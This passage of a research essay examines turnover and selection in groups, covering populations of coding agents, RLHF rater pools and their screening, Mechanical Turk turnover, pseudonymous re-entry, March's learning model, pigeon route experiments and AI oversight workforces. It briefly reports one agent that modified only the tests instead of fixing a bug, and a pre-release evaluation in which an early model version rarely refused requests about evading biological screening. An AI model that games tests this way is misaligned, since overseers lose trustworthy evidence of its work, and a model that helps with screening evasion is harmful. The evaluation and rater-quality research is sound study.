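Part of this gap is probably luck. The population had many attempts at each task, and an agent that fails once may succeed on another try. When the researchers tested the existing method's best Polyglot agent five more times, it averaged 92.0% but solved every task at least once. A single agent given several attempts may therefore match some of the population's apparent extra ability.

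The existing method improves an agent by studying its own records and those of one other selected parent. The alternative also compares how every agent in the population handled the same task, including agents it will never copy. In its 17 records for one software bug, six agents had fixed the bug, ten had submitted nothing, and one had changed only the tests. The comparison led the program to inspect how an agent decides it has finished, and it found that an agent could stop without checking whether it had produced a fix. The next agent included this check.

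After ten generations, the best agent on SWE-bench solved 75.0% of the tasks, and the gap had narrowed to 10.0 points. On Polyglot, the best agent solved 99.4%, with a gap of 0.6 points. The two methods' populations had solved about the same share of tasks, so the improvement came mainly from combining more of the population's abilities in one agent. The advantage also held on tasks not used for selection.

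This gain depended on comparing the agents, not just on reading more records. With the comparison, the best Polyglot agent solved every task in the main run, though it averaged 96.0% over five later tests. When the program received only a separate summary for each agent, the best Polyglot agent did about as well as with the existing method.

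## Rater pools for human feedback

A developer can copy a good AI agent but has to recruit good raters, so a rater pool is more like the firm's panel than like a population of models. One important difference from the panel is that the developer keeps a rater's labels (recorded judgments) after she leaves, so the pool and its dataset can differ in quality.

### Recruitment and screening

OpenAI described how it screened raters in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the 2022 paper that introduced InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. It hired about 40 contractors through Upwork, a freelance marketplace, and Scale AI, a data-labeling company. Applicants flagged sensitive content, ranked a model's answers by quality and wrote their own answers to delicate requests. They also named the cultural groups for which they felt able to judge what was sensitive. The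 researchers did the same flagging and ranking themselves, and looked for applicants who agreed with them about 75% of the time.

OpenAI also hired a second group from the same suppliers without giving them the test, and used none of their labels for training. These untested raters agreed with one another on 77% of comparisons, compared with 73% for the tested raters. Both groups preferred InstructGPT to the older GPT-3 at about the same rate. The second group is a rough neutral comparison, and its results give no sign that the test selected more consistent raters. The test may still have helped with sensitive material, which was one of its main purposes. Agreement is also an imperfect measure of quality, because raters can agree on the wrong answer.

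Anthropic described its own approach the same year in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Its researchers chose crowdworkers mainly by spot-checking their writing, and did not filter them by the quality of their labels. The researchers later found that they agreed with the crowdworkers only about 63% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

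Recruiters now look for professional expertise. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes companies such as Mercor, Surge and Outlier that recruit programmers, lawyers, bankers and journalists for AI developers, sometimes for more than $150 an hour. Forecasters' degrees barely predicted their accuracy in the Good Judgment Project, but a law degree is probably more useful for checking a model's legal advice than for predicting elections.

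A Chinese-language feature, 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), follows a writer identified as Katya through Mercor's hiring process. An AI interviewer called Melvin asked her about her résumé by video. A few weeks later she received an offer that required a contract, a background check and monitoring software on her computer. She joined several hundred people who wrote requests a user might make, ideal answers, and detailed lists of what a good answer should contain. Other workers then reviewed the results.

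Ordinary rating continues alongside such work. Cox (2026) reports in *Inside ‘Project Lily’* that hundreds of OpenAI contractors read real ChatGPT conversations, summarize what the user wants, and rate and critique several possible replies. Anthropic told Cox that it also uses human review.

Training for a new task can be short. Katya's next project held its introductory call on a Sunday evening, 45 minutes after she signed the contract. In *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a survey of 160 US data workers by the union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity, 87% said they regularly received tasks they weren't adequately trained for. If that is typical, some entrants do poor work because they were poorly trained, and removing them won't help much if their replacements get the same training.

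### How choices become a reward model

A reward model gives every answer a score. In the standard method, the difference between two scores determines how likely a rater is to prefer one answer to the other:

probability that A beats B = 1 / (1 + e^−(A's score − B's score))

Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' choices as probable as possible. If 73 of 100 raters prefer answer A to answer B, the best fit puts A about one point ahead. The model also learns which features of an answer go with high scores, so it can score answers that nobody has rated.

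If a fifth of the raters start choosing at random, A's share drops to about 68% and its lead shrinks to 0.77 points. If they instead deliberately pick the answer they think is worse, A's share drops to 64% and its lead to 0.57. The model still ranks A first in both cases, but it needs more labels to rank A first reliably. By a similar calculation, a pool whose members each pick the better answer 63% of the time needs nearly four times as many labels as one whose members pick it 73% of the time.

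If raters' mistakes are independent, a developer can either select better raters or buy more labels, and the choice depends on cost. More labels don't correct mistakes that raters share. If most raters prefer a confident answer to a correct one, the reward model will learn that preference more precisely as the dataset grows.

### Labels outlast their raters

A dataset's quality is an average over the pool's history. Suppose a pool keeps a constant size, loses a random quarter of its members every three months, and gets the same number of labels from each member in that time. After three years, about two thirds of the labels will have come from people who have since left.

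As a result, the dataset improves and worsens more slowly than the pool. The table shows how much of the full gain from selection is present in the pool and in all the labels collected so far, using the plateau formula with a replacement share (r) of 0.3.

| History | Gain in the pool | Gain in the dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Six quarters of selection, starting from the recruits' level | 88% | 66% |
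| Three years at the plateau, then one year of random removals | 24% | 86% |

In the second case, the pool has lost most of its advantage, but a reward model trained on all the labels would hardly show it. The developer would have to examine recent labels separately to notice the decline.

Because labels accumulate, a developer also doesn't have to identify skilled raters before they leave. It can score a rater after she leaves, then give her labels more weight or delete them before training the next reward model. This doesn't recover the wages it paid her, and it works only if the developer recorded who produced each label.

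Old labels also lose relevance as models improve, because they compare answers that the latest model would no longer give. In its 2022 work, Anthropic collected fresh comparisons and retrained its models about once a week. A list of criteria like the ones Katya's colleagues wrote may last longer, because a developer can use it to grade new answers after its author has left.

### How fast raters leave

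The best measurements of turnover come from Mechanical Turk, the site for small paid tasks where Hata and colleagues found that individual workers' accuracy stayed steady. Researchers estimate the size of its worker pool with a method ecologists use to count fish. If a laboratory sees 1,000 workers in one month and 1,000 in another, and 100 appear both times, it can estimate a pool of 1,000 × 1,000 / 100, or 10,000 people. If workers come and go, the overlap shrinks as the time between samples grows, and how quickly it shrinks shows how fast people leave.

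Stewart, Ungemach and colleagues applied a version of this method to 33,408 people who had taken part in seven laboratories' experiments between 2012 and 2015 (*The Average Laboratory Samples a Population of 7,300 Amazon Mechanical Turk Workers*, 2015). About 74% of a laboratory's pool remained from one quarter to the next, which gives a half-life of about seven months. Roughly 1,900 new workers arrived each quarter, about enough to replace those who left.

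*Demographics and Dynamics of Mechanical Turk Workers* (Difallah, Filatova and Ipeirotis, 2018) estimated that the platform's worker population has a half-life of 12 to 18 months. Here too, new workers arrived as fast as others left. The data came from a short survey posted every 15 minutes for 28 months, which 39,461 people answered.

Both estimates may be right, because they measure different pools. Someone who loses interest in psychology experiments leaves the laboratories' pool but may keep working on the site. Difallah and colleagues also accounted for some workers being much more likely than others to take a given task, while Stewart and colleagues assumed equal chances in their main model. The laboratory figure is probably the closer analogy to a rater pool, since a rater who stops taking the developer's tasks has left the pool even if her account stays open.

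If an operator dropped the lowest-scoring tenth of such a pool every quarter, and the score accuracy (ρ) were 0.5, the plateau would be 0.19σ above the recruits with a half-life of seven months and 0.39σ above them with a half-life of 18 months.

Higher pay may not enlarge the pool. In the laboratories' data, the lowest-paid quarter of tasks drew on an estimated 8,400 workers and the highest-paid quarter on 6,200.

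### When new raters get worse

Roitero, Soprano and colleagues (2021) tracked quality as well as participation in *Can the Crowd Judge Truthfulness?*, though they studied fact-checking instead of AI feedback. They paid Mechanical Turk workers to judge whether statements about COVID-19 were true, and repeated the task monthly from May to August 2020. Each month they kept recruiting until 100 new people had finished. On average, 31% of those who started the task finished it, 50% abandoned it and 19% failed the quality checks.

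These figures describe departures from one short task, so they can't be used to calculate a half-life for the pool. In the first month, 61% of the people who gave up had not judged any statements. They may have read the instructions and decided that $1.50 was too little.

The checks stayed the same from month to month, but the workers who passed them did worse work over time. For the last column of the table, the researchers inspected answers to 24 statements that workers often misjudged. They counted an answer as random if it cited an irrelevant web page and gave no real explanation.

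| Month | Starters who failed the checks | Average time per statement | Answers that looked random |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | 14% | 222 seconds | 15% |
| June | 15% | 168 seconds | 20% |
| July | 26% | 182 seconds | 51% |
| August | 19% | 140 seconds | 75% |

The researchers also invited earlier participants back. Their errors stayed about the same, while errors rose with each new group. By August the returning workers were spending 213 seconds on each statement, compared with 140 for the newcomers. Roitero and colleagues therefore attribute the rise in errors to the declining quality of the newcomers rather than the age of the statements.

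The returning workers had practice and had chosen to come back, so their results don't show how well an average member would have done by staying. The decline among newcomers is easier to interpret, and resembles the earlier case of a panel whose entrants get a little worse every round. It happened possibly because each new group excluded everyone who had taken part before, and the most willing workers may have joined first. A developer that hires thousands of people quickly could run into the same problem.

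No published study appears to track the quality of a rater pool for AI feedback as members leave and others replace them. Developers and their suppliers could do this with their own records by having experts check a random sample of labels from the raters who stayed, those who joined and those who left each month.

### Projects that end overnight

Many raters have left recently for reasons unrelated to the quality of their work. Katya's first project paused two days after she started, and a supervisor later announced that it was cancelled.

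The same thing happens on a much larger scale. According to Futurism's *Short Changed*, Mercor suddenly closed a project for Meta called Musen, which had employed about 5,000 people at its peak. *World's youngest self-made billionaires face backlash over alleged pay cuts* (Ngo, 2025) dates the closure to November 11, 2025, and gives the official reason as "project scope changes". In April 2026, a data breach at Mercor interrupted work for Meta again. WIRED's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After Data Breach* (2026) reported that contractors on Meta's projects could not log hours unless the work resumed.

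A whole supplier can also disappear. *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits* (Perrigo, 2026) reported in November that the data-labeling company Sama was winding down.

When a project ends, its replacement share is 100% for that round, however well the operator chose its members. Suppose every project starts with ordinary recruits and then runs with r at 0.3. A project that lasts two quarters gets only about halfway to its plateau, and the next one starts over with ordinary recruits. A supplier can avoid this if it keeps scores from old projects and invites the best people to new ones. Katya had another offer from Mercor within days, so someone who leaves a project doesn't necessarily leave the supplier's pool. But her second project involved different work, and it isn't clear how well a score on one kind of task predicts performance on another.

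The terms of the new offer also affect who stays. Ngo reports that Musen's contractors could move to a similar project at $16 an hour instead of $21. If the best raters had the best alternatives, they would have been the most likely to refuse, and the pay cut would have worked against any earlier selection for quality. No figures are available on who accepted.

### Removing contractors who use AI

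Some contractors do lose their place because of how they work. For a second article, *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, Cox (2026) spoke to three contractors on OpenAI projects, which can each involve more than 10,000 people. Two said colleagues had lost their jobs for using AI. One said this happened "all the time" and was the fastest way to get dismissed. Mercor told Cox that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has used AI to complete a task.

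Contractors who review other contractors' work look for signs of AI use, such as repetitive wording, AI-style punctuation and very fast completion. Under the rules in an internal document, they must judge the overall pattern and may not use AI-detection tools, which are described there as unreliable. The rules also forbid them to explain their suspicions, because doing so would make AI use easier to hide.

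There are no published figures on how many workers use AI, how many of them reviewers catch, or how many honest workers lose their place by mistake. The method also depends on written work, such as critiques, which may contain telltale phrases. Reviewers probably catch less AI use when workers only choose between two answers, because there is no writing to check.

If many contractors consult the same few models, their labels contain the same mistakes, which raises the error correlation (κ). Selecting raters for agreement and speed, as is common, could make the problem worse. Contractors who use the same model will tend to agree with one another and finish quickly, so this selection favors them over people who think for themselves.

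A fourth contractor, who had worked for several AI companies, told Cox about choosing answers at random or deliberately picking the worst, but doubted that it made much difference when hundreds of others rated the same material. The reward-model arithmetic supports that view for a single saboteur, since even a fifth of the pool doing the same would only have narrowed A's lead. The problem would be more serious if many people did this on the same kind of question, or if only one person rated each answer.

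### Practice and feedback

Removing a weak newcomer is a mistake if she would soon have become good. *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (Markiewicz, Bajcar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people improve at a difficult labeling task. Twenty-five people were asked to identify 20 techniques of social influence, such as flattery, in dialogues aimed at adolescents. Each person labeled 30 texts, then about 174 others over two weeks, and then the first 30 again.

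| Measure | First time | Second time |
|---|---|---|
| Average minutes per text | 6.56 | 5.86 |
| Confidence in answers (out of 5) | 3.67 | 3.92 |
| Agreement among experts | 0.383 | 0.405 |
| Agreement among non-experts | 0.290 | 0.286 |
| Score of a model given 30 labeled examples | 0.521 | 0.536 |

All 25 people became faster and more confident, but their agreement rose only slightly, and the change was not statistically significant. The psychologists and communication experts seem to have improved more than the parents, teachers and adolescents. Rising confidence is therefore a poor sign that a rater has learned.

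The models learned slightly better from the later labels, which suggests a small real gain. But Markiewicz and colleagues had no group that relabeled the texts without the practice in between. The participants also attended a question session after the first round and saw the same texts twice, either of which could explain part of the improvement.

Feedback may matter more than practice alone. *A Longitudinal Study on Different Annotator Feedback Loops in Complex RAG Tasks* (Rosenthal, Hanafi and colleagues, 2025) compared two groups who wrote test conversations for IBM over about a year. Each conversation had to challenge an AI system that answers questions from a collection of documents. The seven internal workers could message the researchers and meet them directly. The 40 external workers belonged to an outside company, and all questions and feedback went through its representative.

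The two groups began at a similar level. In a pilot, the external group's conversations used an average of 4.5 different passages from the documents, and the internal group's used 4.0. Both groups then received feedback and more detailed instructions. In the main task, the external group's average rose to 7.3 and the internal group's to 17.1. Reviewers accepted 87% of the internal group's conversations and 69% of the external group's. Before that review, the outside company had rejected 309 of the external workers' 800 conversations, so the gap between the groups' unfiltered work was larger.

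The internal workers did the reviewing, which may have favored their own group. They also earned an hourly wage, while the external workers received a fixed amount for each accepted conversation and so had a reason to hurry. Most of the internal workers had at least five years' experience, while most of the external workers who answered a survey had less than three. Still, the groups' similar results in the pilot suggest that later working conditions, such as feedback or pay, caused much of the gap.

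Practice without close feedback did not reliably correct mistakes. Of ten external workers who had written more than 100 conversations, three still described the steps of the task in the wrong order. An operator who saw only the acceptance rates might dismiss many of the external workers, when direct contact with the researchers could have helped them more. Providing that contact takes more work when turnover is high, because every new person needs the same attention.

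### No clean line between good and bad raters

In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) checked whether a pool consists of careful people and a few careless ones, in which case selection would be simple. They looked for pairs of similar items that the same person had rated, and counted a pair as inconsistent if the two ratings differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale.

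In PluriHarms, a dataset of ratings of how harmful requests to an AI are, the typical rater was inconsistent on 37% of pairs. Across all raters, 36% of pairs were inconsistent, so a few bad raters cannot account for the problem. In a second dataset, PRISM, the typical rater was inconsistent on 56% of pairs, although only 20% of all pairs were inconsistent. The typical rater's figure is probably less reliable in PRISM because raters contributed different numbers of pairs.

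Some inconsistencies were extreme. One person rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another rated the harm of two differently worded requests for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor at 100 and 0. Personal characteristics, including demographics, ideology and psychological measures, explained almost none of the differences in consistency, so an operator couldn't have screened out the least consistent raters by asking about their backgrounds.

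The researchers then removed the most inconsistent raters, which reversed the majority's verdict on whether a request was harmful for 18.6% of requests. Raters with below-median inconsistency gave harm ratings about 13 points higher on average than the rest, so the filter made the pool stricter as well as more consistent.

That doesn't prove the stricter verdicts were right. Someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 will look consistent without reading carefully, which may explain part of the pattern. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is still an open question whether such filtering would improve a reward model. Because consistency varies by degree, any cutoff is somewhat arbitrary, and moving it changes the verdicts as well as the size of the pool.

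### Coming back under a new name

Removing a rater achieves little if they can return the next day with a new account. Friedman and Resnick analyzed this problem in 2001 in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*. In their model, many players meet in random pairs, and each can cooperate or cheat. Each period, some players leave and newcomers replace them. Everybody can see the history attached to a name, but anyone can drop their name and start again under a new one for free.

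The argument runs as follows:

1. A community deters cheating by treating known cheats badly.
2. A cheat who changes her name looks exactly like a newcomer.
3. If the community treats newcomers better than cheats, every cheat will change her name and escape punishment.
4. To deter cheating, the community therefore has to treat newcomers badly until they have earned a good record.

Friedman and Resnick call this paying one's dues. They prove that if players sometimes make mistakes, no stable arrangement can produce much more cooperation than this one. It puts honest newcomers at a disadvantage, and higher turnover means that more of them are affected.

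In a rater pool, the dues might be unpaid tests or low starting pay. Suppose careless work saves a rater $50 worth of effort a week, and the operator catches 5% of careless raters each week. A careless rater then lasts 20 weeks on average and gains $1,000 before she has to re-enter the pool, so careless work is profitable unless the dues are more than $1,000. An honest rater pays the same dues once. With a half-life of seven months, the average stay is about ten months, so the dues cost her about $100 a month.

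Returning members also weaken selection directly. The pool with r = 0.3 that drops its worst tenth each round would normally settle 0.23σ above its recruits. If half of those it removes return under new names, it settles only about 0.10σ above them. If all of them return, it settles about 0.10σ below ordinary recruits. This is worse than no selection because the people who leave for good now come only from the better members who survived the removals.

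Friedman and Resnick consider two alternatives to distrusting newcomers. An entry fee lets the community trust them, but keeps out honest people who expect to earn too little to cover it. The community can instead give each person a single pseudonym that she can't replace, which preserves her privacy while making a bad record permanent.

Mercor's video interview and background check make it harder for a dismissed contractor to return under a false name. But she might apply to another supplier under her real name, and unless suppliers share their records, the second one wouldn't know about the dismissal. Sharing records would fix that, but a wrongful dismissal for using AI could then shut an honest rater out of the whole industry.

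### When disagreement is not a mistake

Unlike forecasting questions, many questions that raters answer have no outcome to check. Two careful people may disagree about whether a joke is offensive or how bluntly a chatbot should give bad news. An operator that removes people who often disagree with the majority or with the researchers may be removing a point of view.

In an invented example of this, raters take a test in which they choose between two answers on many items. Everybody has the same values on 80% of the items, but a minority prefers the opposite answer on the other 20%. The researchers share the majority's values, and raters pass if they agree with the researchers on at least 80% of the items.

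| Rater | Careless mistakes | Agreement with the researchers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careless member of the majority | 15% | 85% | Passes |
| Careful member of the minority | 5% | 77% | Fails |

The test keeps the worse rater and rejects the better one. A longer test would make this more certain, because it would measure the wrong quality more precisely. The remaining raters would agree with one another more, and the operator might take that as evidence that the test had worked.

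Minority views can lose their influence even if nobody removes the raters who hold them. If 60% of raters prefer a cautious answer and 40% a direct one, the reward model gives the cautious answer a slightly higher score. A language model trained only to maximize this score will give everyone the cautious answer. Some researchers therefore propose reward models that track disagreement among raters or adapt to different users.

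An operator can separate values from carelessness by checking whether a rater scores the same item consistently when it is repeated. Someone with unusual but settled views should give similar ratings each time, while someone who answers at random won't. In the example, an operator who judged raters by repeated items instead of the researchers' answers would prefer the careful member of the minority.

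But a consistent rater may not be judging what the developer has in mind. As Ghafouri and colleagues point out, one person may take "helpful" to mean informative and another emotionally supportive. Both can be perfectly consistent, and they may disagree without having different values. The developer then needs to explain the criterion better, and may have to interview the raters to find out how each understood it.

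## When turnover improves a group's judgment

An entrant who doesn't make the same mistakes as the other members can improve the group's aggregate judgment even if she is less skilled than the person she replaced. The plateau formula treats any entrant less skilled than the members she joins as a loss, which is correct for the group's average skill but not always for its aggregate judgment.

In a hypothetical panel of 20 forecasters, each person's errors have a variance of 1. Shared mistakes account for 0.3 of this and individual mistakes for 0.7. The panel's average forecast has an expected squared error of 0.3 + 0.7/20, or 0.335. Five members then leave, and five recruits with an error variance of 1.4 replace them. If the recruits also make the shared mistakes, the panel's error rises slightly, to 0.340. If the recruits' errors are independent of each other's and of the remaining members',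 it falls to about 0.213. In that case, the recruits could have about 11 times the error variance of the people they replaced before the panel's average forecast became less accurate than the original panel's.

### March's model of organizational learning

March (1991), in *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning*, simulated an organization whose members learn from a shared "code", meaning its accepted beliefs and procedures. Reality consists of 30 facts, each either true or false. At the start, each of the 50 members is right, wrong or undecided about each fact at random, and the code has no views. Nobody can check the facts directly. In each round:

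1. Members learn from the code. Wherever the code has a view that differs from a member's, she adopts it with probability p₁.
2. The code changes to match the better members. The program finds everyone who is right about more facts than the code. If most of them disagree with the code about a fact, the code switches to their view with probability 1 − (1 − p₂)ᵏ, where k is the number who disagree minus the number who agree. With p₂ = 0.5 and k = 2, this is 75%.
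3. In the version with turnover, each member leaves with a fixed probability, and a recruit with random beliefs takes her place.

The second step is a form of selection, because only members who know more than the code can influence it. The program identifies these members by comparing everyone's beliefs with the facts, so luck doesn't affect which ones it chooses.

Without turnover, the members' beliefs and those in the code converge until they are all the same, and some of them are false. There are then no differences left to select from, so the beliefs never change again. The organization ends up knowing more if its members adopt the code slowly, because their beliefs stay different for longer and can improve the code more.

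Turnover always lowers the members' average knowledge, but its effect on the code depends on how fast they learn. After 20 rounds, turnover had made the code worse when members learned slowly, but moderate turnover had improved it when they learned quickly. *Exploration and Exploitation Revisited*, which extends March's simulation, also finds that a low level of turnover helps and partly makes up for members adopting the code too fast.

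An invented example shows how recruits help even though they know less. Suppose the code and all the members are right about the same 24 facts and wrong about the other six. A recruit is right about ten facts on average, including two of those six. She can't influence the code when she arrives because she is right about fewer facts than it is. If p₁ is 0.9, she will have dropped about nine tenths of her disagreements with the code by the next round. There is about a 4% chance that she will have kept enough correct disagreements to be more accurate than the code overall, and her beliefs can then influence it. With five recruits per round, this happens in nearly one round out of five.

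If p₁ is only 0.1, the same recruit has roughly 19 facts right after ten rounds. When the replacement share (r) is 10% per round, the average member stays only about ten rounds, so most recruits leave before they know enough to improve the code.

Turnover matters more when the facts change. March also ran a version in which each fact had a 2% chance of reversing in every round. Without turnover, the code improved at first and then declined to chance level. Once everyone's beliefs are identical and fixed, their advantage over guessing shrinks by half about every 17 rounds. When recruits replaced 10% of members each round, the code stayed moderately accurate. The recruits did not know what had changed, but some happened to hold a belief that had just become true, and selection passed it on to the code.

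This benefit depends on recruits whose beliefs are unrelated to the code. March notes that turnover would be much less useful if recruits already agreed with it. A developer that accepts only raters who agree with its researchers may therefore have all the disadvantages of turnover and little of this benefit. Members may also resist leaving, because in a changing world they gain most by staying while others are replaced.

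### Pigeons that improved by changing partners

*Cumulative culture can emerge from collective intelligence in animal groups* (Sasaki and Biro, 2017) reports an experiment on turnover in homing pigeons, which were released 8.6 km from home and tracked by GPS. Each of ten chains began with one bird, which flew home alone 12 times and settled on a route. A bird that had never visited the site then joined it for 12 more flights. The researchers next replaced the more experienced bird with another newcomer and released the new pair 12 times. They continued until each chain had completed five stages, or 60 flights. For comparison, they released ten single birds and ten fixed pairs 60 times each.

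Nobody selected the birds for their performance. The more experienced one always left, much as ageing evolution removes the oldest design.

The table shows route efficiency, the straight-line distance divided by the distance flown. *Naïve individuals promote collective exploration in homing pigeons* gives the final figures.

| Group | Final efficiency | Change in route length, flight 12 to flight 60 |
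|---|---|---|
| Pairs with replacement | 0.92 | 1.2 km shorter |
| Fixed pairs | 0.85 | 0.04 km longer |
| Single birds | 0.83 | 0.05 km shorter |

Each newcomer made the pair less efficient at first, but performance recovered and usually ended up better than before. From the fourth stage on, the changing pairs were more efficient than both comparison groups. By the end, no bird in a changing pair had flown the route more than 24 times, while the other birds had flown it up to 60 times. Because some birds didn't return and some pairs kept splitting up, only eight chains of changing pairs, nine single birds and six fixed pairs remained in the final comparison.

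Sasaki and Biro suggest that the pigeons could tell better routes from worse ones and kept the better, which would be selection of routes rather than of birds. Two later simulations suggest that the birds needn't have judged routes at all.

*Cumulative route improvements spontaneously emerge in artificial navigators* (Dalmaijer, 2024) simulates birds that have a rough sense of where home is, remember past routes and tend to stay together. An experienced bird follows the detour it remembers, while a newcomer remembers none and tends to pull its partner toward home. In the settings that produced the largest gains, birds relied heavily on memory, and efficiency rose by 0.091 per generation with turnover but hardly at all without it. With settings chosen for the best final efficiency, birds relied on memory much less, and fixed pairs scored 0.875, almost the same as the 0.884 for changing pairs.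 Turnover therefore helped most when birds depended too much on old routes.

Banerjee, Francisco and Kao (2026), in *Cognitive simplicity drives collective route improvements in homing pigeons*, built artificial chains from the routes that the single birds had flown. They tried seven rules for combining two birds' routes. Averaging the routes closely matched the changing pairs' results, and always following the better route did no better. Some rules that combined averaging with a preference for better routes outperformed the real pigeons, so selection could have added to the gain from turnover.

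Averaging can explain why two birds at a time could benefit from the experience of more than two. Suppose each bird's own route has an independent error with variance v. The first pair averages two routes, which reduces the variance to v/2. The remaining bird keeps that averaged route and combines it with the next newcomer's, and so on. If V is the variance of the experienced bird's route, the new pair's variance is

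V′ = (V + v)/4

The next pair's variance is therefore 0.375v, and the variance of later pairs approaches v/3, while a fixed pair's stays at v/2. This only roughly describes the experiment, because real newcomers had no established route to contribute. Averaging should also have put the fixed pairs well ahead of the single birds, but they finished only slightly ahead.

### A false judgment that outlived its authors

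Members can also pass on mistakes. *The multiple roles of cultural transmission experiments in understanding human cultural evolution* (Mesoudi and Whiten, 2008) describes a 1961 experiment by Jacobs and Campbell. It used an illusion in which a stationary point of light in a dark room seems to move a few centimetres. People in a group estimated the movement aloud. Some were confederates of the experimenters who gave greatly exaggerated figures, and these influenced the real participants. After each round, the experimenters replaced one member of the group with a newcomer.

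The exaggeration lasted for about four or five replacements after the last confederate left. The estimates then returned to the level of groups that had never included confederates. Until then, the group shared a bias even though every member was honest. A manager who replaced the people responsible for a bad judgment might therefore see no improvement for some time.

The bias faded because newcomers didn't adopt it completely. Suppose each newcomer learns only from the person before her and adopts 70% of the exaggeration she hears. After five handovers, about a sixth of the original exaggeration remains. If each newcomer adopts 95%, more than three quarters remains. Mesoudi and Whiten report that when Zucker repeated the experiment in 1977 and told participants that they belonged to an organization, they passed on the false estimates more faithfully. Turnover may therefore correct shared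 errors more slowly in a workplace with a strong culture than among strangers.

If the experimenters had selected newcomers by how closely they agreed with the group, they would have removed the people whose estimates were bringing it back to the truth, which could have stopped the correction. The proxy scores that some forecasting researchers use have this weakness whenever the whole crowd is biased.

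### When a group can expect to gain

New members help most when the existing members share an error that the newcomers don't. A firm can check this by measuring the error correlation (κ) between recruits and existing members on the same questions. Recruits who trained at the same institution as the existing members may add little.

Newcomers from similar groups may also have little to add. Mesoudi and Whiten describe a 1955 experiment in which Rose and Felton asked groups to interpret ink blots. Groups with fixed membership produced more new interpretations than groups that swapped members, possibly because people who moved repeated ideas from their previous group. Ink blots have no right answer, so the experiment measured novelty rather than accuracy.

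New members are more useful when the task changes, because established members may be good at a task that no longer exists. For example, a panel of economists chosen during a long period of stability might benefit from recruits when a crisis begins, even if the recruits' records look worse. But the newcomers have to differ from existing members in a way that suits the new conditions, and the group has to give their views enough weight to affect its judgment.

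The group also has to pass on what it knows before its experienced members leave. A pigeon could learn a route in twelve flights, so the chains could replace one bird in each pair at every stage. A forecasting panel that replaced its members at that rate would lose much more knowledge if recruits needed a year to learn the work.

Human groups can preserve and improve skills in this way. Mesoudi and Whiten cite experiments in which paper planes flew farther and spaghetti towers got taller as newcomers gradually replaced the original members. None of those experiments included a person working alone for the same total time, so they show that progress can continue despite turnover, but not that turnover caused it.

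### Staff turnover in real organizations

The pigeons flew in pairs toward a fixed goal, and the people in the illusion experiment estimated one simple quantity. Most organizations do more complicated work, and losing experienced staff usually seems to hurt them.

*Collective turnover* (Hancock, Allen and Soelberg, 2016) combined 159 studies of turnover in organizations and their units. The table shows how turnover correlated with several kinds of performance. A negative figure means performance was worse where turnover was higher.

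| Outcome | Correlation with turnover |
|---|---|
| Overall performance | −0.04 |
| Financial performance | −0.03 |
| Efficiency | −0.11 |
| Customer satisfaction | −0.15 |
| Service quality | −0.22 |
| Innovation | −0.23 |

The overall relationship is very weak, but the result for innovation makes it harder to apply March's model directly to a workplace. If newcomers mainly brought useful new ideas, innovation should have been higher where turnover was higher, and it was not.

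These correlations don't prove that turnover lowered performance, since bad management could both drive people away and reduce performance. Poor performance may also make people leave, but Hancock and colleagues found no significant relationship between earlier performance and turnover. In studies that measured turnover first and performance later, the correlation was stronger, at −0.17, which fits the view that turnover does some harm.

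Hancock and colleagues also looked for a moderate level of turnover that was better than either extreme. Using data from 35 studies, they tested whether the square of the turnover rate helped explain performance after accounting for turnover itself. The average result was +0.004, which they interpret as a possible inverted U, with performance highest at moderate turnover. But a positive squared term describes a curve that bends upward, which would mean the harm levels off as turnover rises. Either way, the effect is too small to help an organization choose a turnover rate.

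Most of the outcomes in the table depend on the work of individual employees, whereas a panel produces one combined forecast. The outcomes are therefore more like the average knowledge of the members in March's model, which turnover also lowered, than the accuracy of its code. Hancock and colleagues' results are good evidence that losing experience does harm, but they don't show whether a panel with a strong shared bias would gain from new members.

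Dismissals are the closest match to the firm's quarterly removals. An article in The Psychologist reports that a 2013 meta-analysis by Park and Shaw found no relationship between dismissal rates and organizational performance. The article suggests that the cost of hiring replacements may cancel the benefit of losing unsuitable staff. The same result could also occur if employers often dismissed the wrong people.

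## Keeping quality up in AI oversight workforces

An organization that wants better oversight of its AI systems can recruit better people, measure their work more accurately or persuade them to stay. Which of these helps most depends largely on how quickly people leave.

### Who oversees AI in 2026

Raters are probably the largest group. OpenAI used about 40 to train InstructGPT, and some of its projects now involve more than 10,000 contractors. Other workers review conversations that software has flagged as possibly harmful. Red-teamers try to make a model misbehave, evaluators measure what it can do and whether its safeguards work, and auditors check whether a company follows its own safety rules. Language models now do part of this work.

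Nobody appears to have published a count of the AI oversight workforce. Its turnover is also unknown and can only be estimated by analogy with online workers, whose half-life in research laboratories' pools was about seven months.

Specialist evaluators work in small teams and under tight deadlines. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes one such job. SecureBio, which tests whether AI models could help someone misuse biology, got access to OpenAI's model on October 26 and delivered its final report on November 13, four days before the release. An early version, tested without OpenAI's separate biological filters, rarely refused requests in a test about evading screening, although earlier models tested the same way had refused more often. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a version that refused every such request. Versions with full safeguards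 had refused throughout. The team could recognize the change because it had results from earlier models, which a newly formed team would have lacked.

Fellowships supply some of the newcomers. MATS, an AI safety research fellowship, places about 120 fellows per cohort. According to MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?*, about 394 of roughly 600 applicants at one stage took an optional test in which they judged a hypothetical research direction.

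Six companies are about to create another group of entrants by hiring outside safety auditors. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX met the Trump administration's AI task force in December 2026 and agreed to hire the auditors by December 31, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The accord behind the deadline is nonbinding, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). The companies also set January dates for control standards and board reviews, Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, so some auditors may start before those standards exist.

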